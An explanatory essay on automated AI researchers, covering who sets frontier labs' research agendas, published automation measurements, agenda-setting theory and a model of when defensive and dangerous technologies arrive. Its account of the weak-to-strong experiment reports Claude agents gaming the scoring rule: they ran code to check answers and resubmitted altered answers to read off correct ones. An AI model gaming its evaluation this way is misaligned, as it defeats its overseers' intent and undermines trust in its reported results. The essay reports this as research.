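# Who decides what automated AI researchers work on, and how that authority could be checked

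## What are automated researchers, and how much of the choosing do people still do?

An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research tasks, from writing code to designing and running experiments, with little human help. Frontier companies, which develop AI systems at or near the most capable level, already use automated researchers to help build their next models. This is a form of internal deployment, which means a company's use of an AI system inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases the system. Taken far enough, this practice would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on their use of automated researchers, and neither claims to have reached recursive self-improvement.

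Somebody also has to decide what to research. A company's research agenda is the set of problems it works on, including their order and the share of research effort each receives. The agenda-setter is the person or body whose decision fixes that agenda. Direction-setting means choosing which problems to work on and which results to pursue, as distinct from carrying out the work. A company puts its agenda into practice through its research allocation, which is how it divides compute, automated researchers and staff among research areas. (Compute is the processing capacity used to train AI systems, run them and test ideas.) Some people favour differential technological development, which means deliberately advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. A company can practise it only if somebody with authority over the agenda puts the protective work first.

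A human researcher who spends a month on an experiment can change its direction throughout that month. Automation can separate doing the work from choosing its direction. Nearly all of the evidence on how far this has already happened dates from 2026.

### Doing the work and choosing the work

Suppose a new language model scores badly on questions about long documents. Before work starts, somebody decides that long documents matter, that the low score deserves two weeks of effort and a share of the company's compute, and that some other problem can wait. A person or an AI system then carries out the work by collecting the wrong answers, looking for a pattern in them, writing code to train a small model on altered data, running the training and comparing the scores. Afterward, somebody decides whether to include the fix in the next large training run.

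The decisions at either end of the research process set its direction. The choices in between, such as which explanation to check first, serve a goal that is already fixed. This distinction matters when interpreting the evidence, because a system could become very good at the smaller choices while people still made all the large ones.

Companies have long given employees more choice over their work as they become more senior. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how this works at Anthropic. A newcomer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Favaro and Clark report that Claude, Anthropic's family of models,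 can find the method for an underspecified engineering problem and can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

### A scale for automation, and what it leaves out

AI systems can automate a task to different degrees, so measuring automation requires a scale. Three researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, use one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). They listed more than sixty tasks that make up research at a frontier AI company and grouped them into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it they thought current AI systems automate. Anthropic writes the same levels as AL0 to AL5.

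| Level | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Works as before |
| AL2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews everything |
| AL3 (collaborates) | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces together |
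| AL4 (leads) | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5 (autonomous) | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The Epoch researchers call their ratings quite subjective and hope that others will find better ways to produce them. Anthropic tried to do so for its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), and called the result the R&D Automation Index. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the procedure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records of July 2026, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most specific task categories. Claude then investigated how people at the company carry out these tasks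 and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) that Claude "led" less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development, in the sense of AL4, in February 2026 and 26% by August. By then, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5. That month, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were working on research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

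If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, 26% is at AL4 and none is at AL5, then over 64% is at AL3, where the person still makes the decisions. So in the typical piece of research at Anthropic in August, Claude did large chunks of the work under close human direction. Even at AL4, the system starts from a high-level request it has been given. Mint explains that only an AL5 system would identify the problem and determine what work it requires before solving it. The index could therefore in principle rise from 26% to 100% "led" without any change in who sets the research agenda. A single percentage also mixes coding tasks with planning tasks, and only the planning tasks bear on who sets the direction.

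Having Claude rate how much Claude does is a weakness of the index, because a model that tends to overrate or underrate AI contributions would shift it in the same direction every time. If the rating method stays the same, this bias affects the trend less than the level, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by a biased grader alone.

### OpenAI's accounts of September and November

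OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced person a few days. One of its measures is the agent-workday, or eight hours of agent running time. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been below the human total. Running time measures input, and an agent can spend eight hours on something that a good engineer would finish in a morning.

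OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch's six categories and measured each in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs rose notably afterwards. High-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the output. This is the most direct published evidence on how much agents set the direction of research at OpenAI, and it suggests they do very little of it. Token counts are a poor measure of this, though, because a decision to drop one line of research and fund another may take a single sentence, while the code that carries it out may run to thousands of lines. Planning would therefore make up a small share of the tokens even if agents had a good deal of influence over it.

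OpenAI said, "People still set our research priorities", and added that people judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This is the company's description of its own arrangements, and no measurement supports it. It is consistent, though, with OpenAI's finding that over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

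OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often agents succeed without help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded unaided in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds rates for some broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also lists research judgement and planning experiments among the things agents still do badly.

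Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the gain in these figures could come from better delegation instead of better models. The November figure for running time, 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, also can't be compared with the 3.1 from the September series to get a growth rate, because the 3.1 was a ratio to days of human labour, whereas calendar days include weekends.

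According to the November account, OpenAI asked its researchers who had contributed the core ideas behind two of its models. For GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, researchers in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model) credited people with every idea they named as central, and said models had helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, some pre-training researchers described working ideas out in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

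These are recollections from a handful of people, and it is hard to assign credit for an idea that emerged in conversation, even between two humans. Still, the change between the two models concerns a kind of influence that success rates don't measure. When an assistant proposes the modification that makes an idea work, it influences which result the company pursues, even though a person approved it.

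### How far to trust company figures

Every number so far comes from a company describing itself. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described outside knowledge of the subject as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies have released much more since then, but still voluntarily, and each chooses its own measures.

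Outsiders have begun to check how much AI is accelerating AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published version, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and say where redactions mattered to them, but readers cannot retrace the reasoning. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it, so access alone does not settle the question. Anthropic has said it will go further by hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access comparable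 to that of its own risk staff, to monitor key metrics.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with popular forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks. He finds that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. He mostly leaves out Anthropic because, in his view, the company has not released data of the same detail and quality. If Naam is right, people still do more of the execution than the benchmark charts suggest, and there is no reason in his argument to think that agents have taken over more of the choosing.

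### Tests of judgement

Usage figures show what people delegate today, but not whether an AI system would choose well if someone let it. There are two experiments on that question, both from Anthropic.

In the next-step test, which Favaro and Clark report in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, the company picked a moment when the researcher took a step that led the work off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that moment and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. Across 129 such moments, the best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of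 the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately chose moments that make the human researcher look bad. In a footnote, it reports running the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

It is worth combining the two results. Let *q* be the share of moments at which the human chooses poorly. If the 64% and 20% rates held in general, the model would have the better suggestion in a share of cases equal to

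0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*),

which exceeds one half only when *q* is above roughly 0.68. In other words, handing every next step to the model would pay only if researchers went wrong at more than two thirds of their decision points. This is rough arithmetic, since the two sets were picked from opposite ends and ordinary moments may behave differently. The judge's hindsight also muddies things, because a detour that looks foolish afterwards may have been a sensible bet at the time. What the test does support is a narrower claim, that newer models have become better at spotting a way out when a person is heading down a blind alley. And it concerns the next step within an investigation. Nobody asked the models whether the investigation was worth having.

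The other experiment gave agents much more room. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), set a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only supervision available comes from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. Progress on it has a convenient measure, the "performance gap recovered". Write *W* for the weak model's score, *C* for the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, and *S* for its score under the method being tested. The gap recovered is then

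(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*),

so that 0 means no improvement on the weak teacher and 1 means that the strong model does as well as if it had seen the correct answers.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents, working in parallel for five days and sharing their findings on a forum, recovered 0.97. Their work took about 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000 in computing and access fees. The comparison was uneven in some respects, because the people were tuning known methods while the agents could invent their own and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale Claude model, the improvement was only half a point, which is within the noise.

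People picked the problem, built the data sets and wrote the scoring rule. Within those limits, the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed the experiments. Favaro and Clark conclude that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from, the team improved faster and reached a higher final score than a team without assigned directions, whose members soon converged on a few approaches. More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse, whether it was a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance.

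The scoring rule mattered just as much and was harder to get right. The agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of coding questions, for example, some ran the code to see whether it worked, bypassing both the weak teacher and the strong student. An agent could also change one answer, resubmit, and learn from the change in its score which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and patches to the environment only led to new ones. They conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Whoever writes the scoring rule therefore has a strong influence on the direction of the research, but the agents may pursue what the rule literally rewards instead of what its writer intended.

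Wen and colleagues also question how much human "research taste" is worth. They suggest that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, a sufficiently diverse set of attempts might do the same job, and agents make it easy to run many attempts. This is a serious argument where results can be scored. It is much weaker for decisions about what a company should work on, because no held-out test set shows whether it should have spent its year on weak-to-strong supervision, a faster model or defences against cyberattack. Those options differ in whom they benefit and what they risk, and an organisation with limited compute cannot run all of them to see which scores best.

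### More work behind each decision

The staff closest to the matter are unsure whether people will keep choosing what to research. One OpenAI researcher told the company they had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Favaro and Clark think AI systems may eventually acquire research taste, as they have other skills they once lacked, though today's training methods may never produce it. They also argue that this may not matter greatly, since most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems a fair point about the speed of progress, but somebody still has to choose what to scale up, so the question of who has that authority remains.

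Agents have taken on execution much faster than they have taken on the choice of problems, so each person who chooses a problem now directs more work. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that in mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. The company also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its people.

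Favaro and Clark put direction-setting at a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If it is 5%, and agents could take over the other 95% entirely, a person who used to see one project through would have time to steer twenty. The real multiple must be much lower, since agents still need correction on long tasks and Anthropic finds that human review of code has become a bottleneck, but each person can clearly steer more projects than before. The effect is already visible at Anthropic, which reports that its employees, working with highly capable models, now produce far more ideas, tools and new initiatives than the company has the capacity to pursue. Somebody has to decide which of them get the compute.

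## Why would choosing what automated researchers work on give power over technology?

Whoever chooses which projects get compute also chooses which ones have to wait. This gives them some influence over which technologies exist next year and which arrive a decade later, although people disagree about how much. Political scientists were studying a closely related power long before anyone automated research. They asked what a person gains by controlling the options instead of the final vote in town councils, school boards and legislatures.

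### Control of the options

In the early 1960s, American sociologists regularly found that a few people ran the country's towns, while political scientists just as regularly found that many people shared the power. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) started from this disagreement in *Two Faces of Power*. They argued that studying who wins open decisions misses the power of a person who keeps an issue from ever reaching a decision. If a council chair never schedules a debate on the smoke from the town's largest factory, no vote takes place and the minutes contain no record of the chair's influence.

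Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this "nondecision-making", which they defined as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept confuses covert control with a general bias that keeps an issue off the agenda without anyone acting. In research, too, a company may do no work on vaccines because an executive blocked it, or because everyone there assumed that the company makes coding tools. The vaccine is just as late in both cases, but only in the first did someone use a power that others could take away.

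An agenda-setter can also gain a great deal by writing the only proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and needs half the voters to approve it. The voters cannot amend the proposal, and if they reject it, spending is set at whatever level the law prescribes.

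Suppose the deciding voter would ideally spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If a "no" vote leaves the schools with $6 million, this voter will accept anything up to $14 million, which is equally far from the ideal. If a "no" vote leaves them with nothing, the superintendent can get $20 million. Romer and Rosenthal found that, in general, the worse the fallback, the more the setter gains from making the proposal. Oddly, most voters may be better off if the superintendent can levy some tax without asking them, because a "no" vote would then no longer close the schools.

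A change in Oregon law later provided something close to a test of the theory. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposal often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative, as the theory predicts. Two of the three had built the original theory, but they did not make the change in the law.

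Whoever sets the order of votes can also influence which project wins. Suppose three directors must choose one project by majority vote. Ana ranks cyber defence first, drug discovery second and a better coding model third. Ben prefers drugs, then coding, then defence. Carla prefers coding, then defence, then drugs. Defence beats drugs by two votes to one, drugs beat coding, and coding beats defence. A chair who wants defence can put drugs against coding first, then put the winner, drugs, against defence. A chair who wants coding can start with defence against drugs, then put the winner, defence, against coding. The chair can make any of the three projects win this way without casting a vote.

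McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, extended this to choices that vary along several dimensions, such as how much to spend on each of several fields. The blog post *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* explains that if every option would lose a majority vote to some other option, then all the options belong to a single cycle like the directors' one. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that this is usually the case, so a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. Whoever arranges the votes could then get nearly any outcome. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, accept the theorem but doubt that chairs have so much power in practice. They show that it is much easier to move a majority towards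 the centre of the voters' preferences than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

### From voting to research

Some of this applies fairly directly to research. A project that nobody starts is like the missing council debate, but it leaves even less trace because nobody learns what it would have found. The fallback also matters. If attackers already have AI systems that find flaws in hospital software, and one company has developed the only good defence, a hospital's only alternative to accepting the company's terms is to stay exposed. A second-best defence from a public laboratory would weaken the company's position much as the safety net weakened Oregon's superintendents.

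A research leader can need less consent than the agenda-setters in the theory. Romer and Rosenthal's official needs half the votes, and McKelvey's chair has to find a majority at every step, but a chief executive who divides compute among research areas may not need anyone's vote. The voting theorems therefore apply only where a board or committee makes the decision.

In other ways, the research leader has less power than the superintendent. Voters who approve a budget get that budget, but a company that funds a project may get nothing for its money. The superintendent also has a monopoly on proposals, which a company with capable rivals lacks.

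Bachrach and Baratz would probably hesitate to call the choice of a research agenda "power". In their 1963 paper, they treat power as a relation between people, not mastery over matter. One person has power over another only if they disagree and the other complies for fear of a penalty. Suppose a sentry shouts "Halt or I'll shoot!" A soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries has not yielded to power, because he and the sentry don't disagree. If an intruder charges the gate and is killed, the sentry has used force rather than power. By this test, an executive who funds a weapon before a vaccine has no power over anyone until somebody gives way because of it.

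That definition seems too narrow for technology, because people who have to live with a new weapon may never receive an order they could obey or refuse. It is still useful as a warning against treating a large research budget as proof of control over others. A point borrowed from an earlier political scientist, Carl Friedrich, is also useful here. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will get most of them passed, but may have very little power over Congress. Likewise, a research leader who proposes only what staff and investors will accept can look more powerful than they are.

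### A century of technology in ten years

The order in which technologies arrive matters more when many are about to arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This growth has little effect on overall research while AI does only a small part of it, but once AI systems contribute about as much as all human researchers combined, total research effort starts growing at roughly the AI rate.

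They turn this into numbers with a standard equation from growth economics. Let *A* be the level of technology and *S* the amount of research effort. The growth rate of technology is then

*g* = α*S*^λ*A*^(−β),

where α is a constant. A value of λ below 1 means that doubling the researchers less than doubles the pace, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. A positive β means that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take from earlier economic research, 4% annual growth in researchers supports productivity growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

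For progress to run at ten times the present rate, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold over a decade. In the paper's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold every year for ten years after AI matches human researchers, which multiplies it by about ten million. By the paper's equation, that is enough for more than three hundred years of progress at the present rate.

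To show what such a decade might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. About 200 days then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thought and institutional schedules do not speed up to match. They also compare this to technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

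If they are right, dangerous technologies and the defences against them could arrive within months of one another, and which came first would depend partly on who got automated researchers first. The argument assumes that AI systems will collectively be able to do almost all the cognitive work in research, which they cannot yet do.

Drexler writes in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* that research leaders today learn which problems are too hard by failing at them, and set their ambitions accordingly. As automation cuts months of expert work to days, he argues, difficulty stops being a good reason to choose one project over another, and the main question becomes what a team should build first. He wants planners to give priority to scientific tools, medical advances and other systems with broad benefits over those that would endanger biosecurity or strategic stability.

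Drexler compares new capabilities to gates that open only to those already pushing on them. Nobody can tell in advance which capability is about to become achievable, and the team already working on it will understand the problem best when it does. This extends Bachrach and Baratz's point, because leaving a project off the agenda both delays it and prevents anyone from finding out that it has become easy. Its advocates then have no results to show when the company next divides its compute.

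His argument depends on AI making research easier by about the same amount in every field. If AI makes software research a hundred times easier but vaccine research only twice as easy, vaccine researchers will still have to ask "what can we build?", and software will have a large advantage before anyone sets priorities.

The power to choose a research agenda includes some power over incomes. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, study how to direct innovation towards technologies that raise the demand for labour and create better-paid jobs. In their framework, an innovation is better for workers if it complements their labour instead of replacing it. It also matters how well off the affected workers are and how large a part labour plays in producing the goods involved. Steering does more good where the social safety net is inefficient, because redistributing the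 gains afterwards then works badly. As technology devalues labour, the benefits of steering rise at first but decline past a critical threshold, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. The remaining steering then focuses more on human well-being than on making workers productive.

### A model of arrival times

A small model shows how the choice of agenda could determine which technology arrives first. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Write the arrival time of a technology, in years, as

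*T* = *b* + *R* / (*sN*).

Here *N* is the total research effort available each year, measured in researcher-years (the work one human researcher does in a year). The agenda-setter gives the project a share *s* of that effort, and the project needs *R* researcher-years in total. The term *b* is testing time that adding researchers can't shorten.

Suppose a defence needs 50,000 researcher-years and half a year of testing, while a weapon needs 30,000 researcher-years and a quarter of a year of testing. Total effort starts at 100,000 researcher-years per year. If the defence gets 20% of that effort, it takes 0.5 + 50,000/20,000 = 3.0 years. The table compares this allocation with the reverse, then repeats both with ten times the effort.

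| Total effort a year | Share for defence | Share for weapon | Defence arrives | Weapon arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 5% | 3.0 years | 6.25 years | Defence first by 3.25 years |
| 100,000 | 5% | 20% | 10.5 years | 1.75 years | Weapon first by 8.75 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 5% | 0.75 years | 0.85 years | Defence first by 0.10 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 20% | 1.5 years | 0.40 years | Weapon first by 1.1 years |

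The division of effort decides which technology comes first at both levels of effort, but the gaps are much shorter at the higher level. With the original shares, the defence's lead falls from more than three years to about five weeks. That may be too little time to install the defence anywhere, so the agenda-setter could put the technologies in the right order and still get almost no protection.

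Mistakes also become harder to correct. Suppose the company gives the weapon the larger share and its board reviews research priorities once a year. At the lower level of effort, the weapon is still nine months away at the first review. With ten times the effort, it is finished in under five months, long before that review.

With the original shares, the defence and the weapon arrive together when effort reaches 1.4 million, fourteen times the starting level. With more effort than that, the weapon comes first even though the defence gets four times as many researchers. This is because the research term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, leaving only testing time, and the weapon needs less testing.

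To prevent that, the agenda-setter has to limit the weapon's share. If the defence keeps its 20%, the weapon's share must stay below about 11% when *N* is 100,000, below 6% at one million and below 1.1% at ten million. When research effort is abundant, ranking the defence above the weapon achieves little, and the agenda-setter has to keep the weapon off the agenda almost entirely, which is the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz thought their colleagues had overlooked.

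### Too many researchers on one problem

In the model, twice as many researchers finish a project in half the time. In practice, they get in each other's way, and some steps have to follow others. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ of 0.75, a tenfold increase in effort speeds up a project by a factor of 10^0.75, or about 5.6. Under the original shares, the defence would then arrive in 0.94 years and the weapon in 1.32, a gap of four and a half months instead of five weeks. The weapon would overtake the defence only when total effort had grown about 34-fold. Diminishing returns therefore keep the choice of shares effective for longer, because they slow the approach to the point where only testing time counts.

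The limited evidence on λ comes from human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work suggesting a value above 0.5, and an argument that about half of the apparent crowding occurs because the strongest candidates go into research first, so average ability falls as more people join. Copies of an AI system would have no such decline, so their λ could be closer to 1.

A footnote in the same paper considers a more pessimistic possibility, in which a growing population of researchers first does the work that can easily run in parallel, and further progress then depends on experiments that have to follow one another. Under one equation for this, which assumes that ideas get no harder to find as technology advances, ten million times the research effort raises the growth rate only to about 20% a year. That is still more than ten times the present rate, but the footnote acknowledges that the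 case for a compressed century then "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas do become harder to find. The two equations give very different results, and there are no data from automated researchers at that scale to choose between them.

### Compute, and whether AI has sped up AI

An automated researcher needs compute both to think and to run experiments. If compute for experiments is scarce, adding researchers does little to speed up the work. Suppose the defence in the model needs 2.5 years of experiments at its present share of the company's compute. With ten times as many researchers and the same compute, it still takes 3.0 years. Also doubling its share of experimental compute cuts that to 1.75 years, so in this case the person who divides the compute effectively sets the research agenda.

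*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on how easily AI companies could replace experiments with more thinking. It cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. This shows that experiments use a lot of compute, but not how easily more thinking could replace them. One study tried to measure this from changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but its results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

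They also point out that one slow step can hold back everything else. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any compute, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Progress speeds up and then stalls, unless AI learns to help with the other process too. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as with designing new architectures. Left to itself, then, automated research would drift towards whatever is easy to score, and a company's agenda could end up lopsided without anyone having chosen it.

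The larger question is whether AI's contribution to AI research could keep accelerating progress without more people or compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this depends on the product of three numbers:

(return to research effort) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency).

AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the return to research effort, the gain in research productivity from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. The first is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is estimated at about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The second would then have to exceed 1/6.5, meaning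 that each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

In their September 2026 paper, they roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. They took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers attributed to Claude in a survey and spread it over the 16 index points gained since early 2025. They think fourfold is very likely too high, which would make the true average lower than 9%. They also think the effect has been growing, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current size.

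In November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of work that included internal performance data and about 15 staff interviews. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

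This is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI development, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, far above the measured change in progress. Some of that difference must come from staff overestimating their gains, and some may come from the bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

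METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. That analysis is the most important part of the report for the arrival-time model, because it bears on whether more automated researchers would keep speeding up a project. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of the speed-up could help others go faster. He also reported METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

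Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's interval includes values above and below two, so the benchmark estimate alone does not settle whether the pace has doubled. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

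Feedback from AI into AI research can begin without compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. A company could pass that point before any acceleration is visible, and it could also progress rapidly without ever reaching it. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

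If every project in the arrival-time model went twice as fast, with testing times unchanged, the defence would arrive in 1.75 years and the weapon in 3.25. That 1.5-year gap is much longer than the five-week gap, and the order would still depend on how the company divided its researchers. But METR measured progress in AI models, and its results don't show that research on vaccines or weapons has sped up by a similar amount.

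### Trials, laboratories and other waiting

Physical research differs from software research most in how long testing takes. Some experiments have to follow one another, and human drug trials take a minimum amount of time however clever their designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and also that researchers without laboratory equipment become less useful as their number grows. They allow for this by assuming that labour accounts for about 70% of research effort, in line with its share of research spending, and that physical inputs do not grow. Cognitive effort would then have to increase by a further factor of 3.7 to raise the pace of progress tenfold at the outset, which is small compared with the growth they expect.

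They also reply that simulation can replace some experiments, and that with so much automated thinking available, researchers could plan the remaining ones very carefully. One of their examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They estimate that experimental methods would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But they add that its predictions leave out properties essential to how a drug works, so laboratories still have experiments to do.

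Their main reply is that overall progress is an average, so the slowest fields do not hold it back. Even with no progress in medicine, enough advances in mathematics and computer science could still add up to a century's worth of progress. That may be true, but it doesn't help somebody who needs a particular vaccine. Suppose the defence in the model is a vaccine that requires five years of trials. With the original effort and shares, the vaccine arrives after 7.5 years and the weapon after 6.25. With ten times the effort, the vaccine arrives after 5.25 years and the weapon after less than one year. Adding researchers makes things worse because it speeds up the weapon far more than the vaccine, which still needs five years of trials.

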